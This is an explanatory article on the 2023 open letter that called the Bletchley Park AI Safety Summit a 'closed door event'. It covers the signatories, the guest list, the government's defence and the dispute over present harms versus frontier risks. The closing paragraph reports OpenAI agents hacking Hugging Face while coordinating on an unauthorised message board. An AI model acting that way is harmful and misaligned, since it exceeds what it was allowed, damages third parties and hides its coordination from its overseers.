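# The 2023 open letter calling the Bletchley Park AI summit a "closed door event"

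## The summit and the open letter

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, about the AI Safety Summit his government was to host at Bletchley Park two days later. They called the summit "a closed door event" and a missed opportunity. They said it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that it focused on remote dangers while the companies building the most advanced systems sought to shape the rules. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the campaign group Connected by Data and the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group coordinated the letter.

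### The summit and its subject

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The British government planned for around 100 participants. About 150 people attended, according to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*. AP's *Cutting-Edge AI Raises Fears About Risks to Humanity* reported on the eve of the event that officials from 28 countries, including US vice president Kamala Harris, were due to attend, along with executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, an agreement to cooperate on the safety risks of AI. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) lists the other results: a plan for safety testing, a scientific report led by the computer scientist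 Yoshua Bengio, a British AI Safety Institute, and further summits in South Korea and France.

The summit was about frontier AI. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined this as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. The definition sets no threshold of size or skill, so what counts as frontier changes as models improve. The government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, explained that in October 2023 the term mainly meant the large language models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Officials also allowed for a few narrow systems, built for a single task, that might have dangerous capabilities.

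The summit was to focus on misuse, such as a model helping someone mount a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control, where an advanced system stops acting in line with human values and intentions. Four of its five objectives directly concerned frontier safety: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, and joint research. The fifth was to show how safe development would let AI do good around the world. Bias, misinformation and mass automation were outside the main focus because the government thought they were better addressed through existing international and domestic processes.

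The signatories used another term, existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The word "existential" does not appear in the government's introduction, but the idea was already under public discussion. Earlier in 2023 the heads of leading AI companies had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak said that people did not need to lose sleep over such risks yet, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they came about. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reported the remark next to its account of the letter.

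### The coordinators

The TUC, founded in 1868, is the national federation of British trade unions. At the time of the letter it had 48 member unions with a total of 5.5 million members. Connected by Data is much smaller and younger. Jeni Tennison, a specialist in data policy, founded it in March 2022, according to the Mohn Westlake Foundation, one of its funders. It campaigns for communities to have "a powerful say" in decisions about data and AI, a phrase repeated in the letter's central demand. Open Rights Group has campaigned since 2005 on privacy and free speech online, by lobbying and in the courts. The group's *Who We Are* reports more than 40,000 members and supporters.

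### What the signatories wrote

The letter is about 300 words long, in twelve paragraphs, most of them a single sentence. The TUC printed it in full beneath its press release.

The signatories began by quoting the government's own introduction, which said that AI "will fundamentally alter" how people live, work and deal with each other. "Yet", they went on, the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected. Their argument was largely that if AI will change everyone's life and work, affected communities, as distinct from those who build, buy, study or regulate it, should have a part in deciding what to do about it.

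The signatories also wrote that the involvement of civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business such as charities, rights groups, campaigns and trade unions, "has been selective and limited". As that wording implies, some groups were taking part. The AI Now Institute, which signed the letter, and the Mozilla Foundation are both on the UK government's list of confirmed attendees, published on 31 October, a day after the letter.

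In the next sentence, the letter's best known, the signatories called the summit a "closed door event". They did not explain the phrase, which could mean that few people could get in or that outsiders could not follow what went on. In the second sense it was partly right, because the government streamed the keynote speeches on the first day, but most of the second day, as Connected by Data noted afterwards, happened in private. In the same sentence, the signatories described the summit as "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems, and said these systems were built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". That last charge is the most serious in the letter and the least supported by its text. The signatories gave no example of a company shaping a rule, and did not say whether companies had influenced the agenda or merely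 stood to gain from it.

The signatories contrasted the remote risks with harms from AI systems already in use ("present harms"). Their examples were dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants by identity or postcode, "authoritarian biometric surveillance" (which identifies people by their faces or other bodily features) and "discredited predictive policing", in which software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. They added that small businesses and artists were losing out as "a handful of big tech companies" gained power. This last complaint is about markets and fits a little awkwardly with the others, since it could be true even if no AI system made a bad decision.

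The list includes no cases or figures. One signatory gave examples two days later, on 1 November. In a statement for Amnesty International, Damini Satija, the head of its Algorithmic Accountability Lab, pointed to a system the Dutch tax authorities had used to look for fraud in child benefit claims, which Amnesty's research in 2021 had found to be discriminatory. She also said that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had unfairly subjected disabled people to fraud investigations in an earlier experiment with such technology.

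The signatories also claimed that tackling present harms "will lay the foundations for managing future risks", though they gave no reason why it would. They did not ask the government to ignore those future risks. They closed by insisting that a wide range of expertise and the communities most exposed to harm "must have a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that had to follow.

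The letter gives few specifics. The signatories named no company, proposed no law or regulator, and did not ask Sunak to postpone the summit or invite any particular person. They also did not say who would speak for people profiled by postcode, how many places in a room of 100 would count as "equal", or whether a seat would bring any power over the final text. With two days to go, Sunak could hardly have redone the guest list, so in practice the demand applies to the later work.

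The letter's generality probably made it easier to sign. Organisations that wanted more asked for it under their own names. Paddy Lillis, general secretary of the shop and distribution workers' union Usdaw, called in the union's *Global Summit on AI Safety* (2023) for "a proper legal framework" to protect workers' rights and give workers a voice when employers bring in new technology. Satija wanted regulation centred on human rights.

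### Harsher words in the press release

The coordinators sent the letter out with a press release and three quotations, all blunter than the letter. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said that unions and wider civil society "have been denied proper representation", and that "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only people shaping the future of AI. Connected by Data's version of the release, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quotes Cantwell-Corn, the group's senior campaigns and policy officer, objecting to "the unacceptable domination of AI policy by narrow interests".

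Abby Burke, a policy manager at Open Rights Group, made the strongest criticism. The group's release, *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, quotes her as saying that the government "has excluded those who are experiencing harms", along with critical experts and activists, and was allowing businesses that profit from AI "to set the UK's agenda". She called the risks on that agenda "apocalyptic". The release also used the phrase "dominated by Big Tech", which is not in the letter, and presented the letter's passage on civil society as evidence of civil society's "exclusion".

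The difference in wording affects what would count as a rebuttal. A single invitation to a charity would disprove the claim that the summit shut out civil society, whereas "selective and limited" is a matter of degree and could still be accurate after a fair number of invitations. Reporters tended not to distinguish the two claims. Computer Weekly reported the signatories as saying that the government "has excluded" affected workers and communities, and presented Burke's "apocalyptic risks" as a point from the letter. The Morning Star also used "excluded" in *AI summit is dominated by Big Tech and a ‘missed opportunity’*. Someone who read only the press coverage would think the letter claimed more than it did.

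### Who signed

The press release uses the figure "more than 100" in two ways. The top of the release applies it to "organisations, experts and campaigners" together, while the first line of the main text applies it to civil society organisations alone. The broader count is safer, since individuals certainly signed. The coordinators kept the full list on a separate website, and it continued to grow after 30 October. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *The UK AI Summit*, after governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, that he had only just found the letter in his email and added his name.

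Trade union confederations, which are federations of unions or of national union centres, account for nearly all the people whom the signatories could claim to represent. Computer Weekly gives the memberships:

| Confederation | Where | Members claimed |
|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | United States | 12.5 million, in 60 unions |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | 41 European countries | 45 million, in 93 organisations |
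| International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) | 167 countries and territories | 191 million |

These numbers cannot be added together, because the TUC belongs to both the ETUC and the ITUC, so its 5.5 million members are counted in all three figures. The figures also include all of each organisation's members, whether or not they had heard of the letter. UNI Global Union, a worldwide federation for service workers, and its European branch also signed. The federation's general secretary, Christy Hoffman, called the exclusion of workers' voices "shameful".

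The British unions that signed in their own right included Unite, Unison, Prospect, the National Union of Journalists, the teachers' union NASUWT, United Tech and Allied Workers, and Usdaw, with about 350,000 members. The rights groups that signed included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Article 19, Access Now and Big Brother Watch. Consumers International and the children's rights group 5Rights also signed.

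Support also came from inside the technology world. The signatories included Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser; the AI Now Institute, an American research body that studies the industry's power; and the Open Data Institute (ODI). ODI's *A week in data and AI* (2023) records that the institute signed while also being a partner in the AI Fringe, a series of public events held outside the summit that week. Individual signatories included members of the House of Lords and two people who had advised the government on AI. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired the AI Council, an independent expert committee on AI strategy. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had been interim chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's advisory board, which the government had disbanded that September.

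The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, probably did not sign the letter itself, though it sometimes appears among the signatories. The British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* lists both the institute and the AI Council as signatories, but the coordinators' release mentions only "individuals associated to" the two bodies. The release is the better source because the coordinators collected the signatures, and the qualifier was most likely dropped when the list was repeated elsewhere.

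### Press coverage

The Financial Times reported the story first. *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), a log kept by the organisers, lists 49 entries from 30 October to 6 November: 39 online items, two news agencies and eight broadcasts. Connected by Data's spokespeople appeared in the broadcasts, which included the BBC's main evening news programmes.

The total overstates the attention somewhat. At least three of the online entries are copies of the same AP story, which mentioned the letter in one sentence, and AP also has its own entry. The log also includes the Scientific American article, which is about a different open letter that 11 organisations attending the summit released after the Bletchley Declaration. Even so, far more people must have encountered the argument in the news than in the original, since the letter's website had drawn only about 4,600 visitors by 6 November.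 Many would have encountered the government's answer in the same reports. According to AP, the government insisted that the summit would have the right mix of people from government, academia, civil society and business.

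## Who was invited to Bletchley Park, and how the government defended its choice

On 31 October, the day after the letter, the UK government published the names of the 120 organisations that had confirmed they would attend the summit, so readers could check its assurance that it had the right mix of people. The list included 46 organisations under academia and civil society, 27 governments (not counting the British hosts), 40 companies and similar bodies, and seven multilateral organisations such as the United Nations and the Council of Europe. It included no trade unions or federations of unions.

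### The guest list

"Academia and civil society" is a broad heading. Sorted by kind, its 46 names come out like this:

| Kind of body | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, their research centres and national academies | 20 | University of Birmingham, Oxford Internet Institute, Royal Society |
| Research institutes, think tanks and funders | 20 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Alan Turing Institute, RAND Corporation, Open Philanthropy |
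| Rights and campaign groups | 5 | AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Centre for Democracy and Technology, Future of Life Institute, Mozilla Foundation |
| Human rights body set up by governments | 1 | African Commission on Human and People's Rights |

The line between campaign groups and research bodies is a matter of judgement. AI Now does research as well as campaigning, and the Center for AI Safety, counted here as a research institute, organised the *Statement on AI Risk*. But reclassifying two or three names would not change the proportions much. Campaigners had about a tenth of the places under this heading, and universities and research bodies had nearly all the rest. One of the five campaign groups, the Future of Life Institute, shared the summit's concern with frontier AI and had called that spring for a pause in training the most powerful models. The other four worked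 mainly on rights, corporate power or present harms. AI Now and Mozilla had signed the letter.

A few of the organisations listed under civil society hardly belong there. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency is a public body that funds research. Its chair, Matt Clifford, was also one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Cohere for AI was the research arm of Cohere, which was listed separately among the companies.

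The company group of 40 was more varied than critics suggested. It included young firms such as Conjecture and Imbue, as well as Apollo Research, a small group that tests models for dangerous behaviour. PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* had reported that only top technology firms would attend, with no medium or smaller organisations. Industry also had collective representation through the trade association techUK and the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded that summer. All four founders also attended in their own right. Workers had no collective representation, which is probably the list's clearest imbalance.

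After the summit, David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty International went further than the letter. In PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, they wrote that the guest list was overwhelmingly a narrow section of the AI industry, that no human rights groups were in the room, and that the civil society presence was mostly British think tanks and academics. The first claim is wrong when counted by organisation, since companies and similar bodies made up a third of the list. No general human rights organisation such as Amnesty or Liberty was on it, but the Algorithmic Justice League and the Centre for Democracy and Technology, which both work on rights in digital systems, were, so the second claim is true only if those two do not count as human rights groups. The third claim is right that academics and think tanks dominated, but only 13 of the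 46 bodies were British, while about 20 were American and six came from outside Europe and North America. Nolan and Maryam also said that the few civil society members who got in had received "last minute invites", which cannot be checked against the list.

The list is also limited as evidence because it counts organisations, so a government delegation and a lone researcher count equally. It omits anyone who declined an invitation. In November 2023 an MP asked for the invitation and attendance lists, and the UK government replied with a general description of who had come. In January 2024 another MP asked for names. The government pointed him to the list of organisations and said a fuller list would follow once officials had dealt with data protection rules.

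### A room for about 100

Officials had planned a small meeting from the start. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* justified the limit of around 100 attendees by saying that the summit needed "a small and focused discussion" to meet its objectives. Clifford gave a more practical reason in October when he wrote on X that the venue was small, as Verdict reported. The two explanations are compatible, but a bigger venue would have removed only the second reason for the limit.

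The introduction also set out a criterion for choosing guests. Only a few people from any sector were to be invited, and they had to have "already done thinking in this area", meaning the risks of frontier AI. This favoured specialists. Someone who had lost a job or a benefit because of an algorithm would not normally qualify, however much they knew about the consequences. A union with expertise in AI at work might also fail the test. The TUC, for example, had launched an AI taskforce in September with specialists in law, technology and human resources, but its task was to draft an employment bill.

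The government does not seem to have applied the criterion very strictly. It invited AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League, which were known for their work on present harms and the power of large companies. It also invited Sony, Salesforce and Helsing, a German defence company, none of which is best known for work on frontier safety. If these organisations met the criterion, a union could have met it too.

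The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) confirms the total of about 150, up from the earlier figure of 100. Officials may have counted differently the second time, for instance by including ministers' staff. If they did not, there were about 50 extra places, and the published list gives no sign that any of them went to a union.

Ministers knew early on that people were concerned about who would be invited. In June 2023, days after Sunak announced the summit, a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would ensure appropriate representation for civil society, academia and "those who have experienced algorithmic harm". Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, began his answer with key countries, technology companies and researchers, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary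 records. Later that month, the Archbishop of York raised a similar concern that the summit would be a gathering of business leaders. Camrose replied that the attendees were still to be settled but that the government would have "a broad church", according to Church in Parliament's *Archbishop of York asks about role of civil societies* (2023).

In an exchange on 26 October, four days before the letter, Frances O'Grady, a Labour peer who had led the TUC until the end of 2022, asked how workers' concerns would reach the summit and what plans the government had to invite a TUC representative. Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2023) gives Camrose's written answer in full. He did not say whether the TUC would be invited, but his answer is hard to read as anything but a no. He said the summit was not focused on the labour market or workers' rights, thanked union representatives for their engagement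 so far, and looked forward to continuing it "after the Summit".

### Consultation before the summit

The government's main defence was that people who were not invited could still contribute beforehand. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, hosted a roundtable with a cross-section of civil society groups around the end of August. The government mentioned the roundtable when it announced the summit's objectives on 4 September, but did not name the groups.

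Four official workshops followed in October, and the government said their results would feed directly into its planning. The Alan Turing Institute hosted one on British strengths in AI safety, the British Academy one on AI for the public good, and techUK one on opportunities and risks in the technology sector. On 25 October, the Royal Society hosted one on safety risks across the sciences, which left only a week to act on its results. Members of the public could question Clifford on X and Donelan on LinkedIn.

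In its summary of the full programme, the UK government counted 24 events and said ministers had attended most of them. The six partners it named were the four hosts, the Founders Forum, which is a network for entrepreneurs, and the British Standards Institution. None is a union or a campaign group. There were also roundtables with chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks. The government said hundreds of individuals and organisations had taken part in what it called a "truly inclusive public dialogue".

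Officials acknowledged in the summary that attendance at the summit was limited, and said they had therefore welcomed views from others. Those views overlapped considerably with the letter. Participants raised biased systems, discrimination and the effect on jobs. Some worried that complicated rules would favour large technology companies over small ones. The summary also mentions "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, so officials had heard a version of the letter's most serious charge before the letter arrived.

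It is much harder to tell what they did with it. The summary attributes no views to named participants, warns that any given point may have come from just one person, and lists no resulting changes to the summit. There is some outside evidence of influence. Michael Birtwhistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told PoliticsHome that the scope had widened over the summer, after feedback, to include risks such as misinformation. But his institute was on the guest list, so this is weak evidence of how much people without a place could affect the plans.

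Camrose's thanks to union representatives also make clear that unions had some contact with the government. This complicates, but does not contradict, Paddy Lillis's claim in Usdaw's statement on the letter that it was no surprise a Conservative prime minister "would not engage with trade unions". Lillis was talking about Sunak, who could have not engaged with unions himself even if officials in a department spoke to them.

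### The government's public answers

The government does not appear to have answered the letter point by point. Computer Weekly, Verdict and PoliticsHome reported on it without a government response. So did the news site Left Foot Forward, in Davenport's *Andrew Pakes of Prospect union*, an interview with a leader of one of the unions that had signed. The organisers' list, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances*, includes other items, among them a Financial Times exclusive, and a spokesperson may have replied in one of those. The assurance AP reported about the right mix of people was a general defence of the guest list.

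The engagement summary was not a reply to the letter either, although it was on the government's website by the next day. It does not mention the letter, and officials had promised such a summary before the October workshops took place. *Nations and AI experts convene for day one*, a UK government press release of 1 November, is closer to a reply in tone. In it, ministers presented the summit as a meeting of leading nations, organisations and experts, and Donelan spoke of having "the right people with the right expertise gathered around the table". The local news site NEN printed the whole release with the letter directly beneath it. The two read like an exchange, but neither refers to the other.

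In the House of Commons on 9 November, Kevin Brennan, a Labour MP, asked Donelan why the government had excluded the creative industries. She did not dispute that it had. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records her reply that the summit had lasted only two days and had a strategic focus on frontier AI, so "not everybody could be engaged and attend". She added that ministers had held several roundtables with the creative sector. In a written statement the same day, the government said that the earlier discussions had allowed "a range of voices to be heard" in shaping its decisions (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

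Others had similar complaints. Richard Thomson of the Scottish National Party told Donelan that her government seemed to have taken steps to exclude the devolved administrations. She answered that AI was not a devolved matter and that she had met her Scottish and Welsh counterparts days before the summit. Labour's shadow science secretary, Peter Kyle, told PoliticsHome that the opposition front bench had not been invited. In The Next Web's *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK’s AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023), the investor Ekaterina Almasque called it disappointing that the summit had shut out many AI start-ups.

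These complaints support the government's defence in one respect, because any meeting of 100 or 150 people leaves out nearly everyone with a stake in AI, and each excluded group can make a reasonable case for being invited. The letter alone had more than 100 signatories, enough to take every place at the summit as first planned. Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford, defended the summit along these lines in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*. He thought the alternative was "nothing at all", rather than a better event.

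A shortage of space explains why most unions were left out, but not why all of them were. One seat for the TUC would have taken up less than one per cent of the places. Davenport reported that the Biden administration had included unions in its own AI summit. A better explanation, given in Camrose's answer to O'Grady, is that the government had decided the summit was about something else. Its defence of the guest list therefore depends heavily on its defence of the agenda.

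### Inside the summit

Summit attendees could criticise governments and companies directly, whereas workshop participants in October could only hope that an official would write their points down. Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, took part on both days as a civil society representative. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, told government leaders and company executives that they risked entrenching "the dominance of a handful of private actors". The letter, which AI Now had signed, made nearly the same charge.

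Those who attended did not have an equal part in every session, though. Clifford told MPs on 8 November that the government had meant the first day to be "broad and inclusive" and had split the second into two tracks. Donelan chaired one for ministers from all the countries. Sunak chaired the other, where governments with long-standing security ties to Britain met AI companies to agree on testing new models before release. According to the chair's summary, civil society representatives also met leaders and developers that day. However, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from Sunak's session, names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, but no civil society body, as the parties that recognised the need to work together.

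The public could follow part of the summit. The UK government streamed the opening speeches and published the chairs' accounts of the first day's roundtables that same day, as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Clifford, however, would not tell MPs who had argued for what in the "closed sessions".

### Which words fit

The signatories' most cautious claim, that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited", is the easiest to defend. The government had said much the same in its own documents, when it capped attendance and asked for people who had already worked on the subject. Both sides agreed that the government had been selective, which it considered sensible and the signatories considered a fault.

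"Closed door event" is fair about who could get in, but too strong as a charge of secrecy, at least for the first day.

"Marginalised" describes the position of workers well. Unions had some contact with officials, but none was among the 120 organisations or the six consultation partners, and the minister postponed further discussion with them until after the summit. The word also seems right for affected communities more generally. The Algorithmic Justice League and a few others could speak about what AI systems had done to people, but no organisation on the list attended as the chosen representative of people whom an algorithm had dismissed or profiled. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), civil society attendees called for regulation of such harms.

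Civil society as a whole was not excluded, but the published evidence supports the claim that unions were excluded from the summit itself. The TUC made that narrower claim in February 2024, when it wrote that Sunak's summit had excluded unions. It complained separately that the government had "marginalised" unions in AI policy "along with broader civil society".

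## The dispute over present harms and frontier risks

The letter's second complaint was about what the summit discussed. Though the signatories never set it out as a formal argument, they held that the summit should have put present harms first. In their view, those harms are real and widespread, while the risks of frontier AI are remote and speculative, and the companies that build frontier systems gain when governments concentrate on those risks.

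The signatories' conclusion also depends on a premise they did not state, that attention to frontier risks comes at the expense of present harms. Without that premise, a government could accept the rest of the argument, hold a summit on frontier AI and deal with biased software elsewhere. The British government said it was doing roughly this.

### Sunak's case for the agenda

Sunak (2023) gave the fullest defence of the agenda in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October, four days before the letter. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that criminals could use it for cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He put loss of control last, among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that the consequences would be severe enough to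 justify acting anyway, particularly when the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning.

Sunak also made an argument that did not depend on the risk of extinction. He said that only the companies were testing the safety of their models, and that they had an incentive to build the best ones quickly without always understanding what they could do. He argued that companies should not be "marking their own homework" and that governments needed to do some of the testing. Because AI crosses borders, he said, governments also needed a shared understanding of the risks, which they did not yet have. He wanted the summit to agree the first international statement on those risks and to set up an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

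Sunak's position on law was weaker, at least as an answer to the letter. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute replied in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023) that this ignored a great deal of research into how AI works and its social risks. His reply is most convincing for the systems the signatories had in mind. A government can require an employer to explain an automated dismissal without understanding how a large language model works internally. Even the CBI (2023), a business lobby group that welcomed Sunak's approach to regulation, asked him to balance leadership on frontier AI with "immediate effective governance".

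The UK government left present harms to existing processes, including work at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, and at home the work that followed its white paper on AI regulation. Splitting up work like this is normal in diplomacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares the summit to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss. But the split only helps if the other forums do their share. Under the white paper, existing regulators were to apply general principles without a new AI law, so a union seeking legal limits on automated dismissal had no obvious place to take its case.

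The summit got good reviews for what it produced. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Gill (2023) said that it had achieved its aims, "albeit narrow ones", and that two weeks earlier the results would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the American think tank CSIS called the summit "a substantive contribution" to global AI governance. The signatories had questioned whether the summit's aims were the right ones, and neither assessment settles that. Gill added that the government still had much to do at home on privacy, bias and misinformation.

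### What the roundtables covered

The UK government's summaries of the first day cover eight roundtables. Four dealt with what developers, national governments, international bodies and scientists should do. The other four dealt with risks from misuse, unpredictable jumps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. Judging by their titles, only the last of these roundtables was about society.

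Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired that session, which covered crime, elections and global inequality. Its summary describes known frontier systems as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Participants wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy and liability applied to AI, and to involve a wide range of citizens. The session on national policy also called for action on "existing as well as emerging risks", and the session for scientists included a warning about concentrated power.

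The discussion of loss of control was more sober than the letter suggested it would be. According to the summary, current models posed no existential risk, and it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially escaped human control. But there was not enough evidence to rule this out, and participants thought a pause in some kinds of development might be worth considering.

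Even so, the roundtable summaries leave out almost all of the signatories' own examples. All eight sessions were about frontier AI, whereas software that scores a loan application or predicts burglaries is usually a narrow system. None of the summaries mentions employers, policing, credit or welfare payments. The word "bias" appears once, in a list of problems that AI might help to solve. Sunak (2023) said afterwards, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, that the summit had analysed evidence on "social harms like bias and misinformation". That description fits the government's background paper better than the roundtables, since the paper did cover bias and disruption to the labour market, as the law firm Allen & Overy noted.

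The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, made the same point about jobs. It wrote in *AI as Co-Pilot?* (2023) that work "wasn't on the formal agenda", although Sunak told workers at the end of the summit to think of AI as a "co-pilot". The institute had just heard a Communication Workers Union representative say that postal workers faced demands for more deliveries in each shift with no extra pay.

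### Who gains from a focus on frontier risks

The charge that companies benefit is hard to test, partly because they could benefit in opposite ways. Strict rules would keep smaller rivals out by raising the cost of entering the market, while having no binding rules would leave the big companies free to do as they liked. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, raised the concern about smaller rivals in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. But the summit produced only a voluntary agreement on testing. Kak called that agreement "fragile" until lawmakers put it into national regulation, and asked why developers would choose to change their products in ways that reduced profits.

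The companies did not all want the same agenda, either. Martin reported that Meta, which builds frontier models, came "in force" and took a relatively benign view of the risks. Swoboda and colleagues record that Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, had criticised the summit's focus on existential risk. Both examples weigh against the claim that talk of extinction served the whole industry.

Swoboda and colleagues also examined the broader claim that such talk lets technology executives dominate policy. They thought the executives' existing money and power better explained their prominence, and pointed out that industries such as tobacco have typically played down the dangers of their products. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, so critics of the argument also have interests. A warning can still be true if a company profits from it.

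Kak explained more specifically how the agenda might favour large companies. She said people at the summit talked as if ever larger models were inevitable. Larger models need more chips, cloud computing and data, which a few companies control; she named Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft. On this view, these companies benefit from the assumption that progress means building larger models, whether or not anyone believes AI could cause human extinction. She considered this concentration a safety problem in itself, because dependence on a few suppliers creates single points of failure in the financial system. She wanted future summits "designed to contest, rather than reinforce, concentration of power".

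### What the critics asked for

Few critics wanted the government to drop frontier risks altogether. Mary Towers, an employment rights officer at the TUC, said as the summit opened that the TUC did not object to work on hypothetical future risks, so long as it did not take away from work on existing harms. She put existing harms first, however, and in an interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering she called the definition of frontier AI "quite a distant and technical question" for the TUC.

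Damini Satija of Amnesty International objected more bluntly that Sunak had promoted AI tools against benefit fraud while "completely neglecting" research showing that such systems discriminate. The speech largely supports her objection. Sunak mentioned the crackdown on "benefit fraudsters" in a passage about the good AI could do, and he mentioned bias only to promise that the new AI Safety Institute would study it.

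Seven organisations and five individuals who had taken part in the summit offered the most detailed alternative, in a joint statement published by the AI Now Institute. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, then add new ones that would require independent testing at every stage of a system's development and use, establish legal liability and redress, and let regulators impose sanctions. They considered voluntary measures inadequate. Like Sunak, they said that companies could not be allowed to mark their own homework, but he wanted governments to test models with the companies' cooperation, while they wanted legal obligations and research independent of industry.

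They also explained, as the letter had not, why tackling present harms would help with future risks: society would be unprepared for tomorrow's problems without the "institutions, laws, powers, and accountability" it needed for today's. One of the twelve was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, so some who held this view took those risks seriously. Schaake, who had chaired the roundtable on society, also signed. The twelve cautioned that the summit had admitted only "a small subset" of the civil society groups working on AI, and that they could not speak for the many communities AI affects.

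### Present harms since the summit

In the TUC's press release for the letter, Abby Burke of Open Rights Group said that public bodies in Britain were already exposing citizens to "error and bias on a massive scale". The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, uses machine learning to score the risk of fraud in applications for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* later reported on an internal study that found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

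In July 2025, Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* said that the model had profiled around one million people in the previous year and that internal documents showed consistent bias. The department's own assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, counts 1.4 million advances in 2024 to 2025, worth £0.8 billion, and puts fraud and error on them at between nothing and £60 million. That range could mean that the model works well or that there was little fraud to catch.

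A disparity does not prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in ways relevant to a claim. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, looked into possible bias by nationality. It closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates varied by characteristics such as age and disability. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), included none of these figures but stated that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit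 Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing AI to help choose which claims to review, with staff making all the decisions.

Burke was therefore right about the scale, and there is good evidence that the model treated people unequally. There is much less evidence about how many people wrongly lost money or waited longer for it, partly because of the department's secrecy. According to Big Brother Watch, the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks private. Information about private employers is probably even harder to get. The TUC wrote in July 2026 that workers were still routinely excluded from decisions about technology that reshapes their jobs.

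### Frontier risks since the summit

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) confirmed this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after working at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. OpenAI said it expected such incidents to become "more commonplace" as models improve (Fortune, 2026).

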